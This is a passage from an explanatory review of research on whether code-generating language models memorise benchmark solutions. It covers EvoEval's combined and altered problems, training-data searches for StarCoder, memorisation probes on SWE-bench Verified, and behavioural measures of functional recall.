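GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored about the same on single hard problems (DIFFICULT) as on merged ones (COMBINE), so their scores are no evidence that combination is a special obstacle for them. The other six models scored 5 to 16 points lower on COMBINE than on DIFFICULT. Of the 51 models, 47 did worse on COMBINE, two scored the same on both, and only GPT-4 and Phind-CodeLlama-2 did better. On average, success was 58.7% lower on DIFFICULT than on HumanEval, and 78.1% lower on COMBINE.

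Merging therefore lowers most models' scores further, but a large part of the drop occurs without it. One of GPT-4's failures on DIFFICULT, which doesn't merge problems, closely resembles its failure on the merged grading problem. The task is to return the n longest strings that two lists have in common and, in a tie, to prefer strings that come earlier in the first list. GPT-4's program sorts the shared strings by length and takes the last n, a standard routine that ignores the rule for ties. Given "cat", "dog", "fox" and "goat" and asked for three, it returns "dog", "fox" and "goat", when the right answer is "cat", "dog" and "goat".

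The comparison doesn't rule out memorisation. The problems in DIFFICULT are also new versions of old ones, so a model that relies on stored solutions should do worse on both sets. Xia and colleagues also didn't match the two sets for difficulty, so the larger drop in performance on COMBINE may only mean that merging two problems increases difficulty more than adding a constraint to one.

### Chains that defy expectation

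The strangest results were on COMBINE-NAIVE. GPT-4-Turbo beat ChatGPT by 17 points on DIFFICULT and 12 on COMBINE, but ChatGPT solved 554 of the 1,074 plain chains in COMBINE-NAIVE, while GPT-4-Turbo solved only 471. Claude 3 Opus solved 456, fewer than both DeepSeek models and even Gemini, which solved 467.

Memorisation is a poor explanation for this reversal. Merged problems require more original work than plain chains do, so if GPT-4-Turbo had relied on recall more than ChatGPT did, its score should have dropped at least as much on COMBINE. A more likely cause is something about the form of the chains, perhaps the wording ("First" and then "Next") or the way some models laid out their answers, since a script had to extract the program from each answer before testing it. The chained programs might show the cause, but Xia and colleagues describe releasing programs only for HumanEval and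 the seven main sets.

Models also sometimes solved a chain after failing both of its parents. Across all eight models, this happened in 81 of the 387 cases (21%) in which a model had failed both parents. It should almost never happen if failing a problem means that a model has no stored solution and can't work one out.

Some of these cases would occur because the model got a parent problem wrong by chance, and others because the tests check only the final output and can miss earlier errors. In the digit problem, a first half that returned 253 instead of 235 would still lead to the right answer, 15. The reworded docstrings may also sometimes be clearer than the originals. Each of these causes can also have the opposite effect and make a model fail a chain, or half of a split problem, that it is able to solve.

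The tests for a combined problem can also be stricter than those for its parents. GPT-4 passed the original tests on 135 HumanEval problems, but passed the extended tests by Liu, Xia and colleagues on only 125. If the original tests were used to decide which parents counted as solved, about 7% of GPT-4's programs for those parents were faulty. With two parents per pair, about one pair in seven would include a faulty program, and the more thorough tests in COMBINE might expose the fault.

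Research on mathematics suggests that grading errors can inflate failure counts. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) found an apparent failure of composition in 33% to 48% of problem families, depending on the model. A language model then reviewed these cases and attributed 22% to 29% of them to grading or formatting errors, such as a correct answer that the grading program couldn't read. EvoEval runs code instead of reading answers, so its error rate may be quite different, but Xia and colleagues report no comparable audit of the failures.

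### One answer per problem

Selecting the pairs that a model has already solved seems to guarantee that it can do both parts. With only one greedy answer per problem, it doesn't. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 80% of equally clear wordings. It passes both parents in one wording, and the researchers then test it on a combined problem that words both of them differently. It will succeed in 0.8² = 64% of such cases, even though combining the problems cost it nothing and it had memorised neither solution. (The figure would be higher if the model solved some problems in every wording and others in none.)

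The per-part rate can also be calculated from the chain results. GPT-4's composition percentage of 75.2% on the chains corresponds to solving each part 87% of the time, which is also the share of the smaller DECOMPOSE problems it solved. ChatGPT's 59.3% corresponds to 77% per part, again the same as its share on DECOMPOSE. One would expect the models to do somewhat better on parts they had already solved, so the match doesn't prove that chaining did no harm. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus clearly did worse on the chains, where their results correspond to 69% and 67% per part, compared with 81% and 80% on DECOMPOSE.

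Sampling several answers would show which problems are borderline, but it can also create a misleading gap between results on the parts and on the combined task. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* gives the example of a model that solves each of two parts half the time. In two attempts at each part alone, it has a 0.75² = 56% chance of solving both parts at least once. In two attempts at the combined task, it has a 44% chance of getting both right in the same attempt. The gap appears even though combining the parts made neither harder, because successes from different attempts count together only when the parts are tested separately. Researchers can avoid this by comparing success rates per attempt.

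### Small samples, and GPT-4 as author

GPT-4's decomposition percentage comes from 47 parent problems. Its 95% margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be between 67% and 90%. Gemini's percentage comes from 19 parents and has a margin of about 21 points. With 100 problems in each set, the margin on the difference between a model's DIFFICULT and COMBINE scores is about 13 points. The gaps for GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus are well within that margin, while the larger gaps are close to it or exceed it. Testing more models does little to reduce this uncertainty, because they all answered the same problems and a single badly worded one can cause many of them to fail.

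GPT-4's scores are also in doubt because it wrote the problems. The loop that generated them ended only when two of GPT-4's solutions agreed, which favours problems that it interprets consistently. *Unbiased Evaluation of Large Language Models from a Causal Perspective* (2025) reports that even asking a language model to rephrase questions without changing their meaning introduces bias. Some comes from the generated questions, whose accuracy varies by subject, and some from unfairness between the models being tested. GPT-4 had far more freedom in writing EvoEval's problems than a model has when rephrasing questions.

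The choice of parents is also suspicious. GPT-4 solved 82% of HumanEval but 94% of the 50 problems chosen for DECOMPOSE. The other seven models all did worse on those 50 than on all of HumanEval, and Gemini fell from 62% to 38%. Random selection would be unlikely to produce these differences. Xia and colleagues don't say how they selected the 50. The process may have favoured problems GPT-4 could handle, which would explain why only GPT-4 did better on the parents than on the halves.

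### Controls that would have helped

A later study of mathematics, *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024), shows how to separate some of these explanations. The researchers linked pairs of school-level word problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. In one pair, the first question is how many female unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands, and the answer, 6, becomes the size of a locker in the second. Most models scored below the independence baseline, which here is the product of their success rates on the two sets of questions.

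To find the reason for the gap, Hosseini and colleagues posed the second question alone with its new number filled in. Most models did about as well as on the original version, so they concluded that leaked test questions weren't a major cause. Some models solved the first question less often when the second appeared beside it, overlooking details such as "per month". Compared with posing the second question alone, putting an unrelated question before it did little harm, but models struggled when the second question needed the first one's answer.

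Changing a number in a task is a good way to check whether a model is reciting a stored answer, but it is a weak check for functional recall, because a model that remembers a method can apply it just as well to the new number.

Xia and colleagues could have applied most of these controls to COMBINE-NAIVE with little extra work. They had already written a new docstring for each problem, so they could have measured the effect of the wording by posing each problem alone with its new docstring. They could also have put two problems in one prompt without linking them. Fang and colleagues used ordinary programs to assemble their tasks from human-written material, which removed the bias of having a model write them. They found a steeper decline than the independence baseline predicts.

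None of this would test memorisation directly. A direct test would compare parent tasks whose solutions were in a model's training data with equally difficult ones whose solutions were not. This was not possible for GPT-4, but the 51 models also included StarCoder, whose developers had published the code it was trained on.

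## How much training code do models reproduce?

### Searching the training data

Because StarCoder's training data was published, other researchers could check which benchmark solutions it contained. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, did this for StarCoderBase, an earlier stage of the same model. They studied ordinary problems, not combined or split ones. They looked for the reference solutions to HumanEval and to 500 problems from MBPP, a similar set of short Python exercises. They searched both the Stack, the public collection that supplied StarCoderBase's training data, and the Pile, a public collection that other developers had used.

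Riddell and colleagues moved through the training files one character at a time and scored each stretch by how few edits would turn it into the solution. They then ran the 500 closest stretches through Dolos, a tool for catching plagiarism in student programs, which compares the structure of two programs and ignores variable names. They counted a solution as seen if either the edit score or the Dolos score was 100.

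The Stack contained 18.9% of the HumanEval solutions and 20.8% of the MBPP solutions, even though its makers had tried to remove both benchmarks by matching strings. The Pile contained 12.2% and 3.6%, respectively. StarCoderBase solved 65% of the HumanEval problems whose solutions it had seen and 23% of the others. On MBPP, the figures were 71% and 34%.

StarCoderBase might have done better on the problems it had seen because they were easier. To check this, Riddell and colleagues used CodeGen-NL, a model trained on the Pile. CodeGen-NL solved 19.6% of all the MBPP problems but only 11.5% of the 104 whose solutions were in the Stack. Those 104 problems were therefore harder, if anything, and StarCoderBase probably did better on them because it had seen the solutions. The check doesn't work for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 solutions in the Pile were also in the Stack. By the study's figures,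 about 134 of the 208 MBPP problems that StarCoderBase solved had no perfect match in the part of the Stack that the researchers searched.

A search like this can both find false matches and miss real ones. Dolos gave a perfect score to a pair of functions, one that counts the numbers in a list that are zero or more and one that counts those that are zero or less. The search also misses any correct solution that differs from the reference solution, and any version written in another language.

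Even a true match shows only that the model could have recalled the solution, because recall also requires the model to connect the solution with the problem as worded. StarCoderBase failed some problems whose solutions appeared at least ten times in its training data. One problem was to find the "closest smaller number than n", and the reference solution returns n − 1. That line is common in published code but seldom comes with a description like this one, and StarCoderBase wrote a more complicated program that was wrong.

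### Details missing from the prompt

Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, but they can ask a model for details that the prompt doesn't contain. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, did this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. Normally, a model receives the report and the project's code and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. The change made by the project's own programmers is called the gold patch.

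Liang and colleagues devised three tests that withhold most of this information.

In one test, a model receives only the project's name and the bug report and has to name a file that the gold patch changed. OpenAI's o3 did so for 76% of the reports.

To test whether a model can reproduce a function, the researchers delete the functions that the gold patch changed and give the model the rest of the file, the report and the names of the missing functions. They then measure what share of the five-token sequences in the model's answer also occur in the corrected code. Claude 4 Opus scored highest, at 34.9%.

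In the prefix-completion test, the model receives the lines just before a change, without the report, and has to continue from them. The share of tasks in which a model exactly reproduced at least one complete change ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus.

None of these numbers measures only memorisation. One report, for example, describes a problem with `RidgeClassifierCV` and shows that it comes from the `linear_model` part of the scikit-learn library. Someone who knows the library could guess the file without having seen the fix. An earlier manual review of SWE-bench, cited in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), found that for 32.67% of successful patches the solution was already in the report or its comments. Liang and colleagues partly allowed for such clues by rescoring the file test on reports without file paths or import statements, and o3 still scored 70%.

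They also ran the first two tests on other tasks. The table gives the main results, with the scores on the file test averaged here over all ten models.

| Tasks | Correct file, average | Correct file, o3 | Five-token overlap, Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67% | 76% | 34.9% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 64% | 69% | 28.7% |
| Later reports from the same projects | 50% | 59% | 18.2% |
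| Reports from seven other popular projects | 50% | 55% | 13.9% |

Liang and colleagues concluded that models had memorised particular SWE-bench tasks and were also biased towards the benchmark's 12 projects. The table supports the claim about tasks better than the claim about projects. If the models knew those projects unusually well, they should have done better on later reports from them than on reports from other popular projects such as NumPy and pandas, but the averages on the file test are the same for both groups.

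The difference between Verified and the other sets may have causes other than memory. Human reviewers chose the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which could make the file easier to guess. That selection can't explain why models also scored much higher on the other SWE-bench tasks than on the later reports. Most of the later reports were written after the SWE-bench dataset was built, but not necessarily after the models' training data was collected. The models may have memorised some of those reports too, in which case the gap would understate any effect of memorisation.

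The researchers also compared the models' functions with the code before the fix. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' functions were only a few percentage points closer to the corrected code than to the faulty code. A fix usually changes a small part of a function, so most of the matching text would appear in both versions. High overlap therefore indicates that a model has memorised the function, but not necessarily the fix.

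The prefix test most closely resembles how a language model is trained, but Liang and colleagues ran it only on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the changes are a single predictable line, so without a comparison set there is no way to tell how many of the exact matches were guesses.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review tasks from the original SWE-bench. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, contamination and faulty grading. Engineers re-examined 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. For instance, some tests required a function name that the description never mentions.

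To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had each task's description, gold patch and tests. Over 15 turns, it could change its approach and write the opening words of the other model's answer. A judge model rated how much new detail each answer revealed. Where the evidence seemed strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

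Those examples are of three different kinds. Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of a task from Django, a Python framework for building websites. It produced a close version of the task description and the gold patch itself, including the line numbers. The patch fixes a rule that allowed usernames to end with a line break. The model could not have worked any of this out from the identifier alone, so this is clearly recitation.

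Claude Opus 4.5 was given a short description of a task from Astropy, an astronomy library. It named the right file and method, and quoted a comment and the four lines of code beneath it. The gold patch (the task's reference fix) deletes those lines, so they would have been in any copy of Astropy from just before the fix. The answer shows that the model had memorised code from Astropy, but not that it had seen the fix, which the question had roughly described.

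GPT-5.2 received part of a description saying that Django shouldn't query its database when a username is missing. It replied with the right file and method and a new check that stops the login if the username or password is missing. The text it received didn't mention the password, so the model had probably memorised that detail. OpenAI describes the answer as the exact gold patch, but the model had recalled the line and not where it belongs in the function. Some websites identify users by email address, and Django's code looks for that address if no username has arrived. The gold patch puts the check after this step, whereas GPT-5.2 put it before, so a program that passes the address as an email rather than a username could never log anyone in this way.

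OpenAI doesn't say how often its questioning succeeded, but Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, give figures for a similar exercise in which experts revealed each bug report a little at a time. Every model they tested produced some detail that wasn't yet in the prompt on more than 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and specific parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure includes correct file names, which a model can often guess.

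Extracting a memory also doesn't show that the model uses it to solve the task. OpenAI has one example where a model apparently did. The hidden tests for another Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned this parameter and roughly which version of Django introduced it, then solved the task, which OpenAI had considered nearly impossible to solve from the description.

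Memory of this kind can raise scores, but perhaps not by much on SWE-bench Verified. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the cases it identified as contaminated and recalculated the scores of the ten leading entries, which fell by at most 11.8% of their original value. The drop exceeded 20% on bugs that take one to four hours to fix, but was under 10% on quicker ones. On Multi-SWE-bench, a related benchmark, scores fell by up to 55.9%. Developers have begun to make similar corrections. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe leaving out SWE-bench problems that showed signs of memorisation.

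### Different text, same behaviour

Low text overlap is evidence against recitation but not against functional recall, though some researchers take it as a sign that models aren't relying on memory. In *SWE Atlas*, models' successful programs bore little resemblance to the reference solutions. In *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, 44 of 204 successful patches shared no lines with the real fix, but the paper notes that comparing patches can't rule out memorisation.

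Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, measured functional recall by running programs instead of comparing their text. Their main subject was OLMo-3-32B, whose developers have published its training data and several intermediate versions of the model. Meeus and colleagues used one version from before a late stage of training and one from after it. They selected functions from the data used in that stage, keeping those with distinctive logic such as business rules. For each function, the procedure was as follows:

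1. Both versions of the model receive the function's name and inputs and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, but no description of what it should do. Each writes the rest by greedy decoding.
2. A coding agent prepares ten inputs and runs the original function and both new ones. It compares everything the functions do, including the values they return, the text they print and the errors they raise.
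3. The function counts as functionally memorised if the later version of the model matches the original on at least 80% of the inputs, the earlier version does not, and the later version's text has little overlap with the original.

The comparison with the earlier version makes this stronger evidence than overlap alone, because a competent programmer, or a model that had never seen these functions, might write some of them in much the same way. In one set of Python functions, the later version reproduced 1.6% almost word for word. Overlap alone would attribute all of these to the new training data, but the earlier version had already reproduced 1.2% of the set. Only 0.5% of the functions were reproduced by the later version but not by the earlier one.

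The later version had functionally memorised 1.0% to 3.4% of the functions by the behavioural measure, depending on the programming language and the source of the code. The range was 0.7% to 2.8% for a smaller model in the same family and 0.3% to 0.5% for two older models. Text overlap is a poor substitute for this measure. It missed 92.2% of the functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced in behaviour, and 66.9% of the functions it flagged behaved differently from the originals.

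One of the memorised functions, written in C, identifies the brand of a credit card from its number. It removes digits from the end until two are left. If they form a number from 34 to 37, it returns "AMEX". It returns "VISA" for 40 to 49, "MASTERCARD" for 51 to 55 and "INVALID" for anything else. Given 378282246310005, it is left with 37 and returns "AMEX". The code before the function reads in a card number and checks that its digits are valid, but it doesn't list any brands.

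The later version of OLMo wrote a function with the same brands and nearly the same rules as the original, but organised differently. Its BLEU score against the original, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.01. It still gave the same result as the original on nine of the ten inputs, while the earlier version's function matched on none. A small difference in the rules can easily cause a single mismatch. For example, real American Express numbers begin with 34 or 37, so a function that follows the real rule would disagree with the original about a number beginning with 35.

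This example is weaker evidence than it seems. The C code came from a collection that OLMo's developers had also used earlier in training, so both versions of the model had probably been trained on the function. If so, the comparison shows the effect of training on it again. Card prefixes are also public, so the later version may have learned them from other sources.

A Python function from a different collection, which calculates a sales commission, avoids most of these difficulties. The model received only the function's name and its two inputs, a city and an amount. The later version of the model produced the original's rates for Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv, such as 7% on sales of 800 in Sofia. Its function matched the original on eight inputs out of ten, with a BLEU score of 0.26. The earlier version invented rates for New York and other American cities. Programming skill alone would not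 lead a model to choose those three Bulgarian cities and the right numbers.

Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions differ by more than the tested functions. The late stage of training included much other material, which may have made the model better at programming, so some apparent recall could be improved generalisation. To limit this, they chose distinctive functions and withheld descriptions. Ideally, they would compare two models whose training data differed by only one function, but training a separate large model for each function would be far too expensive.

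The method also misses a common kind of functional recall. If both versions of the model can write a vowel counter because both were trained on hundreds of them early on, the function doesn't count as memorised. The figure of 1.0% to 3.4% therefore measures only the rate at which one stage of training made distinctive functions recoverable. The share of a model's successful programs that come from memory could be much higher.

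The researchers found some evidence that functional recall grows out of repetition with variation. Python functions that the model reproduced in behaviour but not in text had, on average, 83 near-equivalents with different wording in the training data. For functions that it reproduced in neither way, the average was 14. Training on many versions of the same rule should favour learning the rule over any particular text. This resembles generalisation, but what the model learns may be as specific as a table of commission rates.

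### Sensitivity to small changes

Another approach is to change the prompt slightly and see whether the model's performance collapses. Djiré and colleagues applied this to eight open code models on 19 benchmarks. For tasks described in English, they generated five paraphrases, each further from the original than the last. For tasks that start from a program, they replaced more and more of the variable names with random ones. If P₀ is the model's average performance on the original and P₁ to P₅ are its averages on the altered versions, its sensitivity is the largest drop from one level to the next:

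sensitivity = max (Pₖ − Pₖ₊₁).

Suppose one model's scores are 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.25, and another's are 0.90, 0.77, 0.64, 0.51, 0.38 and 0.25. Both lose 0.65 overall, but their sensitivities, the largest drops between consecutive scores, are 0.55 and 0.13. The measure assumes that a model can use a memorised answer only while the prompt still resembles the stored one, so its performance should drop suddenly. The performance of a model that has generalised should decline gradually.

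Djiré and colleagues found little sign of memorisation on several tasks and datasets. When models summarised code in English, median sensitivity was below 0.3. On most code-writing benchmarks it was below 0.4, with QwenCoder and CodeLlama scoring lowest. It was below 0.1 for every model on CVEFixes, a collection of repaired security flaws, and between 0.2 and 0.4 on Defects4J, a set of bugs from Java projects. Many researchers had suspected that models had memorised both datasets. However, StarCoder scored about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems, and Djiré and colleagues suspected contamination.

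Sensitivity is a doubtful measure of memorisation, however. A model that only half understands a type of problem may also fail when the wording changes, and Djiré and colleagues accept that high sensitivity can result from such gaps in knowledge. Low sensitivity doesn't rule out memorisation either. They suggest that a model may have seen some items so often, with small variations, that it can recall them even from an altered prompt, which could explain the low sensitivity scores on CVEFixes and Defects4J. A model that does badly on the original prompt will also have low sensitivity, because it has little performance to lose. And random variable names should have little effect on a model that relies on functional recall.

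Djiré and colleagues list two of the benchmarks, APPS and CodeContest, among StarCoder's training data, which allows a partial check of the memorisation measure. Only APPS stood out on that measure. Either StarCoder memorised APPS but not CodeContest, or the measure failed to detect a benchmark that the model had trained on.

Other methods also give conflicting evidence about memorisation of Defects4J. *ASAD* (2026) cites research that ranked it as the benchmark with the highest risk of memorisation, based on the probability models assigned to its text and how accurately they continued it. The same research found much less evidence of verbatim memorisation in newer models. *ASAD* also argues that models which had memorised the solutions would repair nearly every bug, whereas the best result was 32.5%. That result doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model can memorise only some of the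 solutions, and StarCoderBase failed problems whose solutions appeared many times in its training data.

A sensitivity test needs a comparison with problems that the model can't have seen, to show how much the changes alone reduce performance. Chen, Yang and colleagues included such a comparison in their study of SWE-bench Verified. They renamed files, classes and functions in the benchmark's projects, rearranged and rewrote some of the code, and reworded the bug reports, all without changing what the programs do. The success rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Renaming caused most of the drop, and rewording the reports caused almost none of it.

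They then disguised 110 tasks that were newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise had lowered the same model's score from 46.8% to 35.6%, a loss of about a quarter of its successes. This difference supports the view that familiarity had helped the model on the older tasks. But losing a quarter of its successes on the new tasks would have meant solving only about five fewer, and chance could hide a difference that small.

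Familiarity with a project is also different from remembering a fix. One Django task took the model 37 steps in its original form and 217 when disguised, but the patch was the same. The disguise had kept the model from using its knowledge of where things are, which any experienced Django programmer would also rely on.

### From recall to failure

These studies show that models recite some code and reproduce the logic of other code, and that seeing a solution makes a model more likely to solve the problem. But Xia and colleagues wanted to explain why models fail on new problems, and recall of old solutions doesn't explain that by itself.

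Suppose a model recalls the solutions to a share r of the old problems and solves any other problem with probability s. It scores r + (1 − r)s on the old problems and s on equally difficult new ones. With r = 0.4 and s = 0.5, it scores 70% on the old problems and 50% on the new. Recall accounts for the 20-point difference, but the model fails half of the new problems because it can't work them out, and it would fail just as many new problems if it had never seen the old solutions.

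Memorised code can cause a failure only if the model reproduces it in place of a better answer. GPT-5.2's misplaced login check would be an example if the model had submitted it as a fix when it could have written a correct one. To show that this happens, researchers would have to find wrong answers that match an old solution, on problems the model could otherwise solve.

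## What happens when a familiar problem is changed?

### Old answers to new problems

Karmakar, Prenner and colleagues (2022), in *Codex Hacks HackerRank*, found wrong answers of this kind. They gave Codex 115 Python problems from HackerRank, a website of programming challenges. Codex solved 111 at the first attempt, and the other four once the prompt included a few worked examples.

The researchers then left information out of the prompts. HackerRank's tests require a program to read its input and print its output in one of many possible formats. When the prompt omitted the format, Codex still passed the tests on 84 of 100 problems. The researchers also gave Codex only the first sentence of 88 problems where that sentence doesn't state the task, and it wrote a complete working solution to 33. From a sentence about a Dr. John Wesley, who has a spreadsheet of students' IDs, marks, classes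 and names, Codex wrote a program that computes the average mark, as the full problem requires. It couldn't have worked out the task from that sentence, so it must have recalled the problem.

Recall helped Codex on these prompts, but it caused errors when Karmakar and colleagues changed the task. They altered 20 problems for which they could easily think of a variant, and Codex failed 17 of the new versions. One original task was to add the numbers in a set. When asked to multiply them instead, Codex wrote the same program, which would print 9 for the set {2, 3, 4} instead of 24.

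Multiplying the numbers is no harder than adding them, so difficulty can't explain that failure. The evidence is weaker for the other 16. Karmakar and colleagues write that Codex "often" gave the original solution, but they don't say how often. They also don't report testing whether Codex could solve the altered tasks when they were described in new words. Codex almost certainly could have multiplied a few numbers, but some of the other variants may have been too hard for it.

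Codex handled some changes well. In Fizz Buzz, a common interview exercise, a program checks which numbers in a range are divisible by three and which by five. Codex also solved the exercise with almost every other pair of divisors the researchers tried. Programmers have published many versions of this exercise, so Codex may have learned the rule rather than one particular text, which would be consistent with Meeus and colleagues' results on functional recall.

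On another problem, Codex could apply the logical operation XOR but not the less common NAND or XNOR. That problem came from HumanEval, which OpenAI had kept out of Codex's training data, so Codex was probably not repeating a memorised solution. It may have seen fewer examples of the rarer operations in training. A model can therefore fail an altered problem even if it has never seen the original.

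EvoEval's SUBTLE set applies the same idea to 100 HumanEval problems. Each problem has one small change, such as an inverted or replaced requirement. For example, the altered version of `vowels_count` counts only lowercase vowels, so the answer for "ACEDY" is now 0, while the old solution still returns 3. Xia and colleagues judged the new problems to be about as hard as the originals, but the success rate of the 51 models tested was on average 24.0% lower than on the original 100.

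Xia and colleagues also compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with instruction-tuned models, which have been further trained to follow requests. The instruction-tuned models lost 7.6% and the base models less than 1%. They took this as a sign that instruction-tuned models may have memorised HumanEval or trained on contaminated data.

However, those two figures compare SUBTLE with all 164 HumanEval problems, and the 100 problems SUBTLE is based on are easier than the rest. This comparison can hide most of a weak model's losses. Suppose a base model solves 40% of HumanEval, 52% of the easier 100 and 40% of SUBTLE. Its score doesn't fall by the published measure, but it falls by 23% when SUBTLE is compared with the original 100 problems. A strong instruction-tuned model has less room to score higher on the easier problems, so the published measure hides less of its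 loss. If it solves 80% of HumanEval, 90% of the easier 100 and 74% of SUBTLE, its score falls by 7.5% by the published measure and by 18% against the original 100. The instruction-tuned models' larger loss could therefore come from the choice of baseline.

Xia and colleagues' two sets of reworded problems avoid this difficulty because they cover all 164 problems and leave the tasks unchanged. Instruction-tuned models lost 3.4% with longer descriptions and 4.0% with shorter ones, while base models gained 0.5% and 2.1%. Instruction-tuned models therefore seem more sensitive to wording, but the effect is small compared with the 24% average loss on SUBTLE.

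That loss still doesn't show how often models answered the old problem. For `vowels_count`, a program that counts capital letters would be evidence of recall, but one that crashes would not. Xia and colleagues don't sort the failures in this way.

### How similar are the wrong answers to the old solutions?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this resemblance in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*. An earlier version was titled *Memorize or Generalize?*, and its Memorization Risk Index has since become the Harmful Memorization Index.

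Most altered benchmarks start from the problem description, but Zhang and colleagues start from the solution:

1. GPT-5 changes one central piece of logic in the reference solution. It keeps the function's inputs and most of its structure, and it may not add extra `if` statements.
2. GPT-5 edits the original description to fit the new code, changing as little of the wording as possible.
3. GPT-5 then checks that the description and code agree and that the new task is about as hard as the old one. The new solution must also pass its own tests.
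4. Four experienced Python programmers review every pair of tasks, and rejected pairs go back to the first step.

One original task is to convert a number to binary, so that 8 becomes "1000". The rewritten task is to give the binary digits in reverse order, so that 8 becomes "0001". Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a code model from Alibaba, solved the original task but failed the rewritten one.

The researchers rewrote 378 short problems from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, and 1,140 from BigCodeBench, whose problems are harder and often require software libraries. Reviewers rated 91% of the MBPP+ rewrites and 79% of the BigCodeBench rewrites as similar in difficulty to the originals. The rest were split about evenly between easier and harder.

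The index has two ingredients. The first is the similarity between the model's answer to each rewritten task and the *original* reference solution. For task i, this is

Sᵢ = (ASTᵢ + Editᵢ) / 2,

where ASTᵢ measures how far the grammatical structures of the two programs overlap, and Editᵢ measures how few edits would turn one program's text into the other's. Both run from 0 to 1. Sim is the average of Sᵢ over all the rewritten tasks.

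The second ingredient is the relative drop in accuracy:

RAD = max(0, 1 − accuracy on rewritten tasks / accuracy on original tasks).

The index is Sim × RAD. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, solved 38.0% of the original BigCodeBench tasks and 19.6% of the rewritten ones, so its RAD is 0.48. Its Sim is about 0.27, which gives an index of 0.13.

Zhang and colleagues multiply Sim by RAD because similarity is not a fault in itself. If only one piece of logic has changed, a correct new program should look much like the old one. A model that reuses the old structure and makes the right change has a high Sim, but its accuracy doesn't drop, so its index is zero. The index is also low when a model fails with programs unlike the original, because its RAD is high but its Sim is low.

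The table gives the results for four sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct. The size is the number of adjustable values in the model, in billions.

| Model size | MBPP+: original → rewritten | Index | BigCodeBench: original → rewritten | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 57.7% → 45.5% | 0.060 | 22.8% → 9.6% | 0.144 |
| 7B | 68.5% → 62.7% | 0.024 | 38.0% → 19.6% | 0.130 |
| 14B | 70.4% → 67.5% | 0.011 | 38.9% → 24.6% | 0.084 |
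| 32B | 75.1% → 77.3% | 0.000 | 44.0% → 27.0% | 0.114 |

The largest model handled changes to the simple MBPP+ problems without overall loss, but it lost more than a third of its successes on BigCodeBench. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B showed the same contrast, with an index of 0 on MBPP+ and 0.088 on BigCodeBench. If large models tended to repeat old solutions whenever a problem looked familiar, they should have done so on MBPP+ too, since its problems are short, public and old.

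The type of change also mattered. When the rewrite reversed the logic of MBPP+ tasks, for example by asking for the smallest item instead of the largest, the 14B model solved 80.9% of them, compared with 72.1% of the originals. Replacing one function with another, much like the change from sum to product that Codex failed to handle, lowered its score from 75.0% to 71.2%. Changes to constraints, such as loop bounds or conditions, lowered it more, from 64.0% to 48.8%. A model that ignored the changes and recited memorised solutions should have failed on reversed logic too.

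Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of training a model further. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce reference solutions. PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, rewards it for programs that pass all the tests. They trained models on four-fifths of BigCodeBench and tested them on the rest. For Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning raised the index from 0.072 to 0.182, and PPO only to 0.080. The results were similar for the two Qwen models they trained.

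The number of tasks solved hardly changed, so the rise in the index is weaker evidence than it seems that imitation makes models repeat old solutions. By the published rates, the untrained Llama solved 59 of the 228 original test tasks and 37 of the rewritten ones. After supervised fine-tuning it solved 63 and 35, and after PPO 61 and 39. Most of the rise in the index came from similarity, which went from 0.19 to 0.41. A model trained on BigCodeBench's reference solutions will write in their style, so its wrong answers will resemble any BigCodeBench solution more closely. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the fine-tuned model had not trained on the test tasks, so the increase can't come from memorising their solutions during that training.

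A related weakness of the index is that it multiplies two averages, so the answers that resemble the old solutions may not be the ones that fail. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report a version that includes only tasks whose originals the model solved and counts similarity only where the model fails the rewrite. This version still can't distinguish the old solution from a nearly correct solution to the new task. In the binary task, a program that returns "1000" for 8 solves the old problem. A program that reverses the digits but doesn't remove the "0b" that Python puts in front of binary numbers returns "0001b0". Both programs fail and resemble the old code, but the second is an attempt at the new task.

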